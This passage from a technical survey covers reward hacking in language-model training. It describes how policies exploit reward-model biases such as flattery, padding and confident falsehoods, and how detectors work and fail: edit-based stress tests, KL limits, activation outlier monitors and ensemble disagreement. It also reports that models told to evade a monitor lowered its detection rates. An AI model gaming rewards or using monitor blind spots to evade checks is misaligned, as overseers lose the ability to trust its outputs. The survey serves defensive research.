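where V is the policy's current average proxy reward. A response that scores below V loses probability whether it is slightly or far below, so misranking two bad responses lowers accuracy without affecting training much. An error can even help. In one simulation the best response was worth 1, a mediocre but more common one 0.8, and all others −1. A policy trained on these true values moved to the mediocre response and stalled there. When the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

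Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on responses that are improbable at the start hardly affect training. This can be consistent with the example of the rare trick because their threshold for "improbable" falls exponentially with the length of training. The result therefore covers short runs much better than long ones.

An adjusted accuracy measure does not penalize a misranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track best-of-n and PPO results significantly more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Better test pairs may therefore capture some of the information that other benchmarks miss. For now, a low benchmark score is informative,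 but a high score does not rule out collapse.

### Changing one feature at a time

Held-out accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not which features cause its errors. An auditor can test a feature by taking a response y to a prompt x, changing only that feature to get y′, keeping the content fixed, and calculating r(x, y′) − r(x, y). If adding empty sentences raises the score, a policy can increase its reward by padding its responses.

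In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way, using 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the researchers compared these two versions. Both had been rewritten, so any other traces of rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the preferences of four reward models and three commercial language-model judges.

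Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon. The judges preferred the flattering version 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

An edit that changes the score shows that the reward model is sensitive to the edited feature, but whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on what people want. For example, the reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human votes on only about 15% of these pairs, because people liked the lists too.

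Some of the bias probably came from the comparison data. In 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models appear to have amplified such tendencies. Across the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with reward model preferences.

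Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected response. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so they would not have helped a developer choose between the more and less biased models.

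Testing a reward model does not require human votes when the right answer is known. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 and a padded correct answer of about 477. Padding should not change how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one.

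Answer length affected how often all five reward models preferred the correct answer, but not in the same direction. An older model favoured padding so strongly that it often picked the correct answer when that answer was padded, although it did no better than chance on answers of normal length. Several newer models more often preferred a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. These newer models would have passed a test that checked only for that preference.

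Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. All five reward models significantly preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training against such a reward model rewards a policy for sounding certain even when it is guessing.

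Some of these faults were easy to correct. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations separately for responses with and without a feature, and took the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer, but did not work well for flattery or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. They conclude that these last two biases are too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture.

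In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used human votes on unedited responses. From a large set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, they collected pairs in which style favoured one response but people preferred the other. Five reward models scored the response people preferred higher in 20% to 51% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues raised the average by 18 points by editing only the final layer, which turns activations into a score. Policies trained against one edited reward model were less verbose and less flattering, with similar quality, according to Claude Sonnet 5. This connects a bias in the reward model to the behaviour of a trained policy, though the policies were judged by a model rather than by people.

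Each of these tests requires somebody to think of the feature first. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias that few auditors would have thought to test for. The researchers had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when both kinds were trained on the same comparisons, and the researchers traced it to the underlying pretrained language models. A reward model's scores can therefore reflect preferences that none of the people who supplied the comparisons expressed.

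In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find features without a preset list. They trained a language model to compare a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one and propose a feature that explained the higher score. An editor then added that feature to the low-scoring response and removed it from the high-scoring one. The explanation counted as correct if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it, and they used correct explanations to train the language model further.

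On 300 new pairs scored by one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions. GPT-4o managed 36%, and a method restricted to a fixed list of attributes managed 21%. So more than half of even the best explainer's proposals failed at least one of the two edits. Applied to 50 pairs from another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the method turned up six suspect features:

- padding
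- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's details back
- adding neighbouring topics
- decisive language
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

These features are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and an auditor can test each one separately. However, language models decided which features were superficial, without a human vote like the one that cleared the use of lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

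About 70% of the repair's gain also came from having more data. Training RM-Mistral-7B on pairs in which the rejected response had the suspect features raised its score on a reward hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7, while the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2. To find flaws that nobody has hypothesized yet, auditors can train an adversary to search for bad responses that the reward model scores highly.

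### The Evaluator Stress Test

The edits described so far test a reward model on its own. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) adapts them to warn of exploitation during training. Its Evaluator Stress Test checks whether a response's score comes from its format or its content.

For each response y with score J(y), the procedure makes five format edits, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and keeps the length within 5%. It also makes five content edits, which paraphrase the response or extract its key information while keeping the format. The two sensitivities are the average drops in score:

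Δfmt = J(y) − average J(format edits)
Δcnt = J(y) − average J(content edits)

They combine into one statistic,

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Akter and colleagues flag a response when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold chosen on separate labelled data. If both sensitivities are positive, this means that format accounts for more than 1.5 times as much of the score as content.

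An edit is useful only if it makes the intended change, so automatic checks require the original and edited texts to be similar in meaning and to imply each other. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits passed, and people agreed that meaning was preserved in 87% of a sample. The checks matter because the false positive rate was 6.2% overall but 18.3% when format edits failed them. Stricter thresholds raised precision to 80.1% and lowered recall to 71.3%.

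#### Problems with the statistic

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only when neither sensitivity is negative. In their own example of an exploit, Δfmt is +0.31 and Δcnt is −0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. This still triggers the alarm, but when Δcnt is negative, a small change in it can reverse the result. With the same Δfmt, a Δcnt of −0.30 gives a G of 31, while a Δcnt of −0.32 gives −31, which counts as clean. Treating negative sensitivities as zero would fix this.

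The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the score changes. A response that loses 0.02 points from format edits and 0.01 from content edits has a G of 0.67, so it triggers the alarm even though format hardly affects its score. This case may be common, because the content edits have to preserve meaning. A judge that scores only substance should give a faithful paraphrase nearly the same score, so Δcnt would be close to zero and a trivial dependence on format would be enough to push G past the threshold.

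Akter and colleagues also offer a guarantee. When G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge's score is supposed to exceed true preference H by at least a certain amount:

average of J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · Δcnt − δ

Here δ, at most 0.15, allows for imperfect edits, and a further small deduction covers mistakes by the checks. At τ = 0.6 the right-hand side is 1.5·Δcnt − 0.15, which is positive only if Δcnt is above 0.10. When Δcnt is zero, the guarantee is only that the score is no more than 0.15 too low, and when Δcnt is −0.12, no more than 0.33 too low. Neither is evidence of exploitation, so the guarantee doesn't help detect responses that score well on format alone, which are the ones the test most needs to detect.

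The bound can also fail when Δcnt is larger. Suppose a response deserves 8 and the judge gives it 8, but gives the reformatted versions 7.7 and the paraphrases 7.85. Then Δfmt is 0.30, Δcnt is 0.15 and G is 0.67. The bound implies that the judge overrated the response by at least 0.075, but the judge scored the response correctly and underrated the edits. The proof misses this case because it omits a term for the judge's error on the reformatted text. The test can still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

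#### What the experiments found

Akter and colleagues trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on four tasks, with DPO and with RLHF, and used GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. Three people labelled each of 1,200 items, 300 per task, and found exploitation in about 17%. Besides running the edit test, the detector tracked the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores and checked reasoning.

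The headline results are a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These are almost certainly not averages, because they match the figures for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, which are the highest of the eight results by task and judge. The detailed comparisons on all 1,200 items give a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%. At those rates, the detector would flag about 215 items, of which 154 would be exploits. If only 1% of responses were exploits, its precision would drop to about 11%.

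The baselines were scored on the same items. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.534 |
| Format features, such as bullets and headers | 0.565 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.651 |
| KL divergence | 0.652 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
| Full detector without the edit test | 0.694 |
| Judge prompted to resist manipulation | 0.700 |
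| Full detector | 0.734 |
| Full detector with the resistant judge | 0.789 |

The edit test added 0.04 to the detector's F1, more than either of the other two components. But a judge told to watch for manipulation achieved an F1 of 0.700 without any edits.

The edit test also mainly catches exploits that depend on format, as its design implies. It caught 76% of those, but only 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations. Tracking the correlation with human scores caught 67–71% of these last three types. But this requires fresh human scores, and the published protocol requires human labels only for the initial calibration and occasional recalibration. When models trained with a description of the edit test and instructions to evade it, precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%.

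Akter and colleagues report that alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The alarm came at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 and at checkpoint 3 with Llama-3-70B. But under the protocol, checkpoints 1 to 5 are reserved for calibration and no alarm can be raised until checkpoint 6. If people noticed the decline three checkpoints after those alarms, at around checkpoint 7 with GPT-4 and checkpoint 6 with Llama-3-70B, a developer who followed the protocol would have had at most one checkpoint of warning.

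The lead time also depends on what counts as a decline. Akter and colleagues measure it from the point when the policy's human win rate drops below 50%. Over-optimisation begins earlier, when the win rate passes its peak, so an alarm could come three checkpoints before the drop below 50% and still come after the peak.

Finally, whenever the detector flagged more than 10% of a sample, it triggered a correction that cut the scores of exploitative outputs by 20%, switched between judges at random or filtered the data. The human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, and the correlation between judge and human scores ended at 0.82 instead of 0.61. The 8.3-point gain in win rate shrank to 5.1 points without the score penalty and to about 5.5 without judge switching, while filtering made little difference.

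This is encouraging because the outcome is a human preference, not another model's score. The alarm's contribution is less clear. The detector flagged about 18% of responses on the labelled items, well above the 10% that triggers a correction, so at that rate the corrections would have been active most of the time. Applying the same penalty and switching judges at every checkpoint, without a detector, might have worked about as well.

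## Warning signs during training: distance, outliers and disagreement

Tests with edited responses show which features a reward model overrates, but not when a policy has begun to exploit them. Developers can monitor a training run with three signals that need no new human labels: how far the policy has moved from its starting point, how unusual the reward model's internal representations of its responses are, and how much several reward models disagree about those responses. All three measure unfamiliarity, so they detect exploitation only to the extent that exploits are more unfamiliar than improvements.

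### KL divergence as a budget

Estimating KL divergence takes very little compute. The trained policy writes a batch of responses, both policies assign each response a probability, and the estimate is the average of ℓ = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). This estimate is noisy and can be negative in a small batch, although the true KL divergence never is. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged ℓ²/2 instead.

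This substitute matches the KL divergence only while the two policies are close. If ℓ is normally distributed over whole responses and the true divergence is K nats, the substitute averages K + K²/2. It therefore gives 0.105 for a divergence of 0.1 nats, but 60 for a divergence of 10. A limit copied from another team's training run may be far too loose or too strict if the two teams estimate KL differently.

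A KL limit works because over-optimisation begins at a fairly stable KL divergence when little else changes. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold scores of two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A developer who has located the peak once with human labels could stop similar runs near it. But the limit has to change with the training method, the reward model and the amount of comparison data, and a strict one lowers performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and this significantly lowered the final gold score.

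KL divergence also can't distinguish improvement from exploitation of the reward model. Suppose that a tenth of the starting policy's responses have some feature, and that training gives the feature to every response but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3 nats, whether the feature is a correct answer or a compliment to the user. Over-optimisation can therefore occur while KL divergence stays small. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence, and that severe over-optimisation occurs even under strict KL limits.

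### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can earn a lot of undeserved reward while staying very close to its starting point, if the reward model's errors make its scores heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

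e^(ax) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0

In other words, the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws meet this condition, while normal and exponential distributions do not. The proof then constructs a policy with a high proxy reward and a low KL divergence:

1. Set the starting policy's average proxy reward to zero, and choose a high threshold t.
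2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others equally.
3. The average proxy reward is now at least about c, because a share c/t of responses score more than t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

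Since c can be any number, there is no limit to the proxy reward available at a tiny KL divergence. For example, let P(U > t) be 1/t³ and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, one in 100 of the policy's responses scores above 1,000, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, one response in 100,000 scores above a million, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), the same gain in proxy reward would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

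Another theorem extends this from distributions of scores to language models. A language model adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every reweighting of complete responses corresponds to some policy. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy has almost the same average true value. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true value gains almost nothing, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

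They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the optimal policy favours valuable responses as strongly as it would without any error. The policy's factor exp(U/λ) equals exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ), and if V and X are independent, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of V. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds, using a simpler model, that independent, normally distributed errors do little harm. But if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value has, higher scores go with lower true value among the top scorers.

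#### Do reward models meet the assumption?

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

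Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger reward model scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might find something worse, and scores that look light-tailed don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even if the errors were heavy-tailed, training might not find the low-KL policies in the proof, which are only one family of high-scoring policies.

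Heavy tails, then, probably don't explain over-optimisation in these reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value instead. A variation on one of their examples shows how this can cause over-optimisation even with light tails. In this version, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact except for poor responses, those with a true value between −2 and −1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average true value is about 1.6 for responses that score above 2, 0.5 for those above 3, and −1.0 for those above 4. The very highest scores mostly belong to poor responses with large positive errors, although the error averages zero at every level of quality.

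*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more. KL is the average of log(π/π₀), whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π₀, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. In the power-law example, it is 11.5 nats at the threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 at a million, so it rises as exploits become rarer and more extreme, whereas KL falls. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps proxy reward bounded for a broad class of tails that fall faster than any power law. A common exploit with a moderately inflated score, such as flattery, would still stay within the limit.

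Developers could also measure the tail directly. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does this for each prompt, but it rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. Bounded rewards cannot cause catastrophic Goodhart, so the paper's results don't show whether reward models meet Kwa and colleagues' assumption.

### Outliers inside the reward model

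KL divergence compares only probabilities, whereas a reward model's internal activations encode what a response is like. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model whose activations would make exploits easier to spot. An encoder turns the prompt and response, X, into a short vector S, with 128 numbers in the best-performing version, and the model computes its score from S alone. Training maximises

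I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here Y records which response people chose, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The objective is an information bottleneck: the first term rewards vectors that help predict people's choices, and the second, weighted by β, penalises any other information about the response.

Mutual information is hard to calculate, so Miao and colleagues trained on an approximation. The encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws S from it. The training loss is the ordinary comparison loss plus β times the KL divergence of that distribution from a standard normal. If the encoder gave every response the same standard normal distribution, the KL penalty would be zero, but the model could not predict choices. Training therefore favors keeping only the details that help predict them.

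An information bottleneck doesn't discard a feature just because it predicts choices for the wrong reason. If people usually chose the longer answer, length remains useful for prediction. Policies trained against InfoRM did write much shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model, but the objective alone doesn't guarantee this.

#### Measuring separation

To monitor training, Miao and colleagues took responses from the starting policy and the trained policy and encoded both sets with InfoRM. They then calculated a Cluster Separation Index in three steps:

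1. Group the trained policy's vectors into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from each centre to the nearest vector from the starting policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 10. If 20 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 4, it rises to 8 + 80 = 88. The index works less well for scattered outliers. DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, normally gives all points outside any cluster the same label, and the published pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. Outliers on opposite sides of the ordinary responses could then be treated as one cluster centred among those responses, and add almost nothing to the index.

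With a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of a training run on helpfulness prompts and stayed high. With InfoRM, it remained much lower. Miao and colleagues found similar jumps on 16 datasets, which coincided with the appearance of outliers. Because the index measures outliers, this agreement is expected and doesn't show that the outliers are exploits. They relied on GPT-4 to judge that.

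GPT-4 judged whether each response was over-optimised, using a supplied list of known faults: excessive caution, departing from what the user wanted, and large amounts of repetitive, meaningless text. In two-dimensional plots, most of the responses it flagged lay far from the starting policy's. This is decent evidence that the outliers include familiar, conspicuous failures. It is much weaker evidence about exploits missing from the list, such as a fluent and persuasive wrong answer, which the encoder might also fail to separate from ordinary responses.

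Miao and colleagues turned the index into a stopping rule. At each evaluation, the rule divides the latest change in the index by the average of all previous changes, and it stops training if the result exceeds 10. This catches sudden jumps but can miss gradual exploitation, because if the index rises by the same amount every time, the ratio stays at 1 however far the policy has moved. The researchers acknowledge that the method has some delay and requires running the model on test data.

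#### Later versions

The successor, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the cluster index with a test of each response. It uses the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

s is the response's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors. The formula measures distance relative to normal variation. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 2 counts as 4, but with a standard deviation of 4 it counts as only 0.5.

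If the starting vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least as large arising by chance. The method flags a response when this probability is below 1%, and uses the share of flagged responses to measure how severe the exploitation is. About 1% of ordinary responses should therefore trigger a false alarm. But Miao and colleagues first remove the more extreme starting vectors to make the rest approximately normal. This makes ordinary variation look smaller than it is, so the actual false alarm rate could be higher.

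The experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits had much larger distances than other responses, though the labels still came from a list of familiar faults. Exploits and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, which casts doubt on the earlier cluster index because it used that measure.

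Both versions depend on InfoRM's bottleneck, because outliers in a standard reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to exploits. A developer can still train a policy against a standard reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor. The 2025 version can also subtract a multiple of the distance D from the reward during training, which improved results in GPT-4 evaluations. But once training penalises the distance, a low share of outliers partly reflects that penalty, so it is no longer independent evidence that the policy is sound.

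*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tests whether monitors still work after training of this kind. Its monitors, one of them a simple linear probe, read the policy's activations. The researchers used the monitors' output to adjust the reward, then ran 553 labelled responses through the models at steps 360 and 720, with three random seeds. Two monitors still flagged nearly all the exploits, with few false alarms. A variant of one of them no longer worked at its original threshold, but its AUROC for individual tokens was still above 0.99, so recalibrating it might be enough. This shows the monitors could still detect exploits that the researchers supplied. The test did not include new responses from the trained models, which may have learned different kinds of exploits.

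### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds should agree about familiar responses. If a policy moves to unfamiliar ones, their scores may diverge, and a developer can use the variance of the scores as an alarm. A group of reward models used together is an ensemble. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn its scores into a single reward:

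- the mean
- the lowest score, also called the worst case
- the mean minus a constant times the variance

The table shows how these rules work with three reward models and a constant of 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic answer that one model overrates | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
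| Padded answer that all three overrate | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one because one large mistake outweighs two correct scores. The other two rules avoid this, but all three rank the padded answer first. The variance of the padded answer's scores is about 0.007, the same as the good answer's, so an alarm based on disagreement wouldn't detect it.

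#### The case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They kept these labels in one version of the data and reversed 25% of them in another, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. They then trained five proxies that differed only in random seed, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, and with 3,000 steps of PPO.

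For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the scores led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. Under PPO, these two rules only reduced over-optimisation on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, stopped it with no notable loss in performance.

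They also tracked the variance during PPO. When the policy trained on the mean, variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones, from a much higher starting point. Disagreement therefore rose as the policy produced outputs that the proxies scored unreliably. An alarm would have to compare the variance with its level at the start of the run, because any fixed threshold would depend on how noisy the labels were. When training penalised the variance, the variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. Steady variance is less reassuring under such a penalty, because the policy could still learn exploits on which the models agree.

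#### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward model ensembles trained on real data instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each copy, or 25 per size, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news accurately.

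On held-out data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Agreement on the Reddit task also fell during RLHF, most with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. These results support using disagreement as a warning sign, and suggest that an ensemble is less informative when its members share a pretrained model.

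Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, the win rate over the starting policy with the largest reward models was 85.3% for single models, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% for ensembles whose members did not. Another reward model, trained on the same data, judged these comparisons. A language-model judge not trained on that data found more over-optimisation in the RLHF runs, so the first judge probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

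Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five exploits that the most diverse ensembles failed to prevent:

- The assistant wrote lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the responses in the comparison data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

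The last two make sense for a policy rewarded for accuracy, because a summary that says little contains few mistakes. Every reward model can learn this shortcut, so using several doesn't help much.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. Suppose three reward models add 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 points for every extra word, and extra words have no value. At 500 extra words, the mean bonus is 5 points, while a penalty of half the variance is only 0.08. The penalty grows with the square of the number of extra words, so it eventually outweighs the bonus, but the penalised reward keeps rising until the answer has 15,000 extra words.

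Afrin and Shihab proved that an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores alone. Enlarging the ensemble does not remove a shared error either, because it averages out only independent errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for trained policies. If an ensemble's k reward models are right on average, the policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce, at a rate of 1/√k. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the optimal one for the biased reward.

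Disagreement's usefulness as a detector therefore depends on how many exploits are particular to one model. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, it did slightly better than KL divergence and somewhat worse than their full detector. Disagreement may also be a poor guide to where human labels would help most. Afrin and Shihab cite 2022 work by Gleave and Irving in which a reward model learned no more from comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement than from comparisons chosen at random.

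*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that using evaluators from different developers did not reduce shared errors enough to prevent reward exploitation. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward based on how confidently four language models answered "Yes" when evaluating its solutions. The evaluators were the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. These evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on human comparisons, and the reward was the average of their scores. Using the lowest score might have worked better, and the experiment does not show whether disagreement among the four would have given any warning.

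## Estimating approval of a new policy from old human feedback

Off-policy evaluation uses existing human judgements of the starting policy's responses to estimate how people would judge the trained policy. KL divergence, outliers and disagreement show only how unfamiliar a policy's responses are. If the estimate falls while the proxy reward rises, the policy has probably begun to over-optimise. The method works when the two policies are close, but the number of labels it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between them.

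### Three estimators

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) adapts three standard estimators to human preferences. The old policy π₀ produces an ordered list A of responses to a prompt x, and a person ranks them. Z is 1 if the person ranks the policy's first response highest, and 0 otherwise. The function r(x, A) gives the probability that Z is 1. The aim is to estimate V(π), the average of r(x, A) over lists from a new policy π, without showing any of those lists to people.

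The estimators are easier to follow when each list is a single response and Z records whether a person approves of it. Suppose that training has made a policy much more flattering:

| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old policy's responses | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the new policy's responses | 20% | 80% |
| Approval by people | 70% | 40% |
| Approval predicted by a reward model | 70% | 90% |

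People approve of 67% of the old policy's responses and would approve of 46% of the new policy's.

The direct method fits a reward model r̂ to the old judgements, samples from the new policy and averages the predictions:

V_DM = average of r̂(x, A) over the new policy's outputs

In the example this gives 0.2 · 0.70 + 0.8 · 0.90 = 0.86, so approval seems to have risen. The direct method is itself a learned reward model, and its error is the average of r̂ − r over the new policy's responses, which is the error the audit is supposed to find. An auditor who uses the proxy as r̂ only gets the proxy reward back on a different scale. A new reward model trained on the same comparisons may do little better, because such models shared many of their mistakes in the ensemble experiments.

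Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) doesn't use a reward model. It multiplies each old judgement by a weight that shows how much more often the new policy would produce that output:

V_IPS = average of W · Z over the old data, where W = π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)

To see why this works, note that A appears in the old data with probability π₀(A|x). For a given prompt, the expected value of W · Z is therefore

Σ π₀(A|x) · [π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] · r(x, A) = Σ π(A|x) · r(x, A)

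which is the new policy's value. The old policy must give some probability to everything that the new one produces. In the example, the weights are 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for plain answers and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for flattering ones. The estimate is 0.9 · 0.22 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 8 · 0.4 = 0.46, which is correct.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and uses the weights to correct it:

V_DR = V_DM + average of W · (Z − r̂(x, A)) over the old data

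The estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the reward model is right. If the weights are right, the average of W · r̂ equals V_DM, so the two cancel and leave the IPS estimate. If the reward model is right, Z − r̂ averages zero for every output, so W · (Z − r̂) also averages zero, even with wrong weights. In the example, the estimate is 0.86 + 0.1 · 8 · (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.46. It usually varies less than IPS because a reasonable reward model predicts much of Z, so the weights multiply smaller differences.

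### Ignoring the order of a list

Weights become erratic when people rank long lists. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders, and two policies can give the same order very different probabilities. But a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list, not on their order. Bhargava and colleagues therefore weight each unordered set S by ν(S|x)/ν₀(S|x), where ν and ν₀ are the probabilities that the new and old policies produce that set in any order. They also replace Z with the new policy's probability of choosing the person's favourite from the set:

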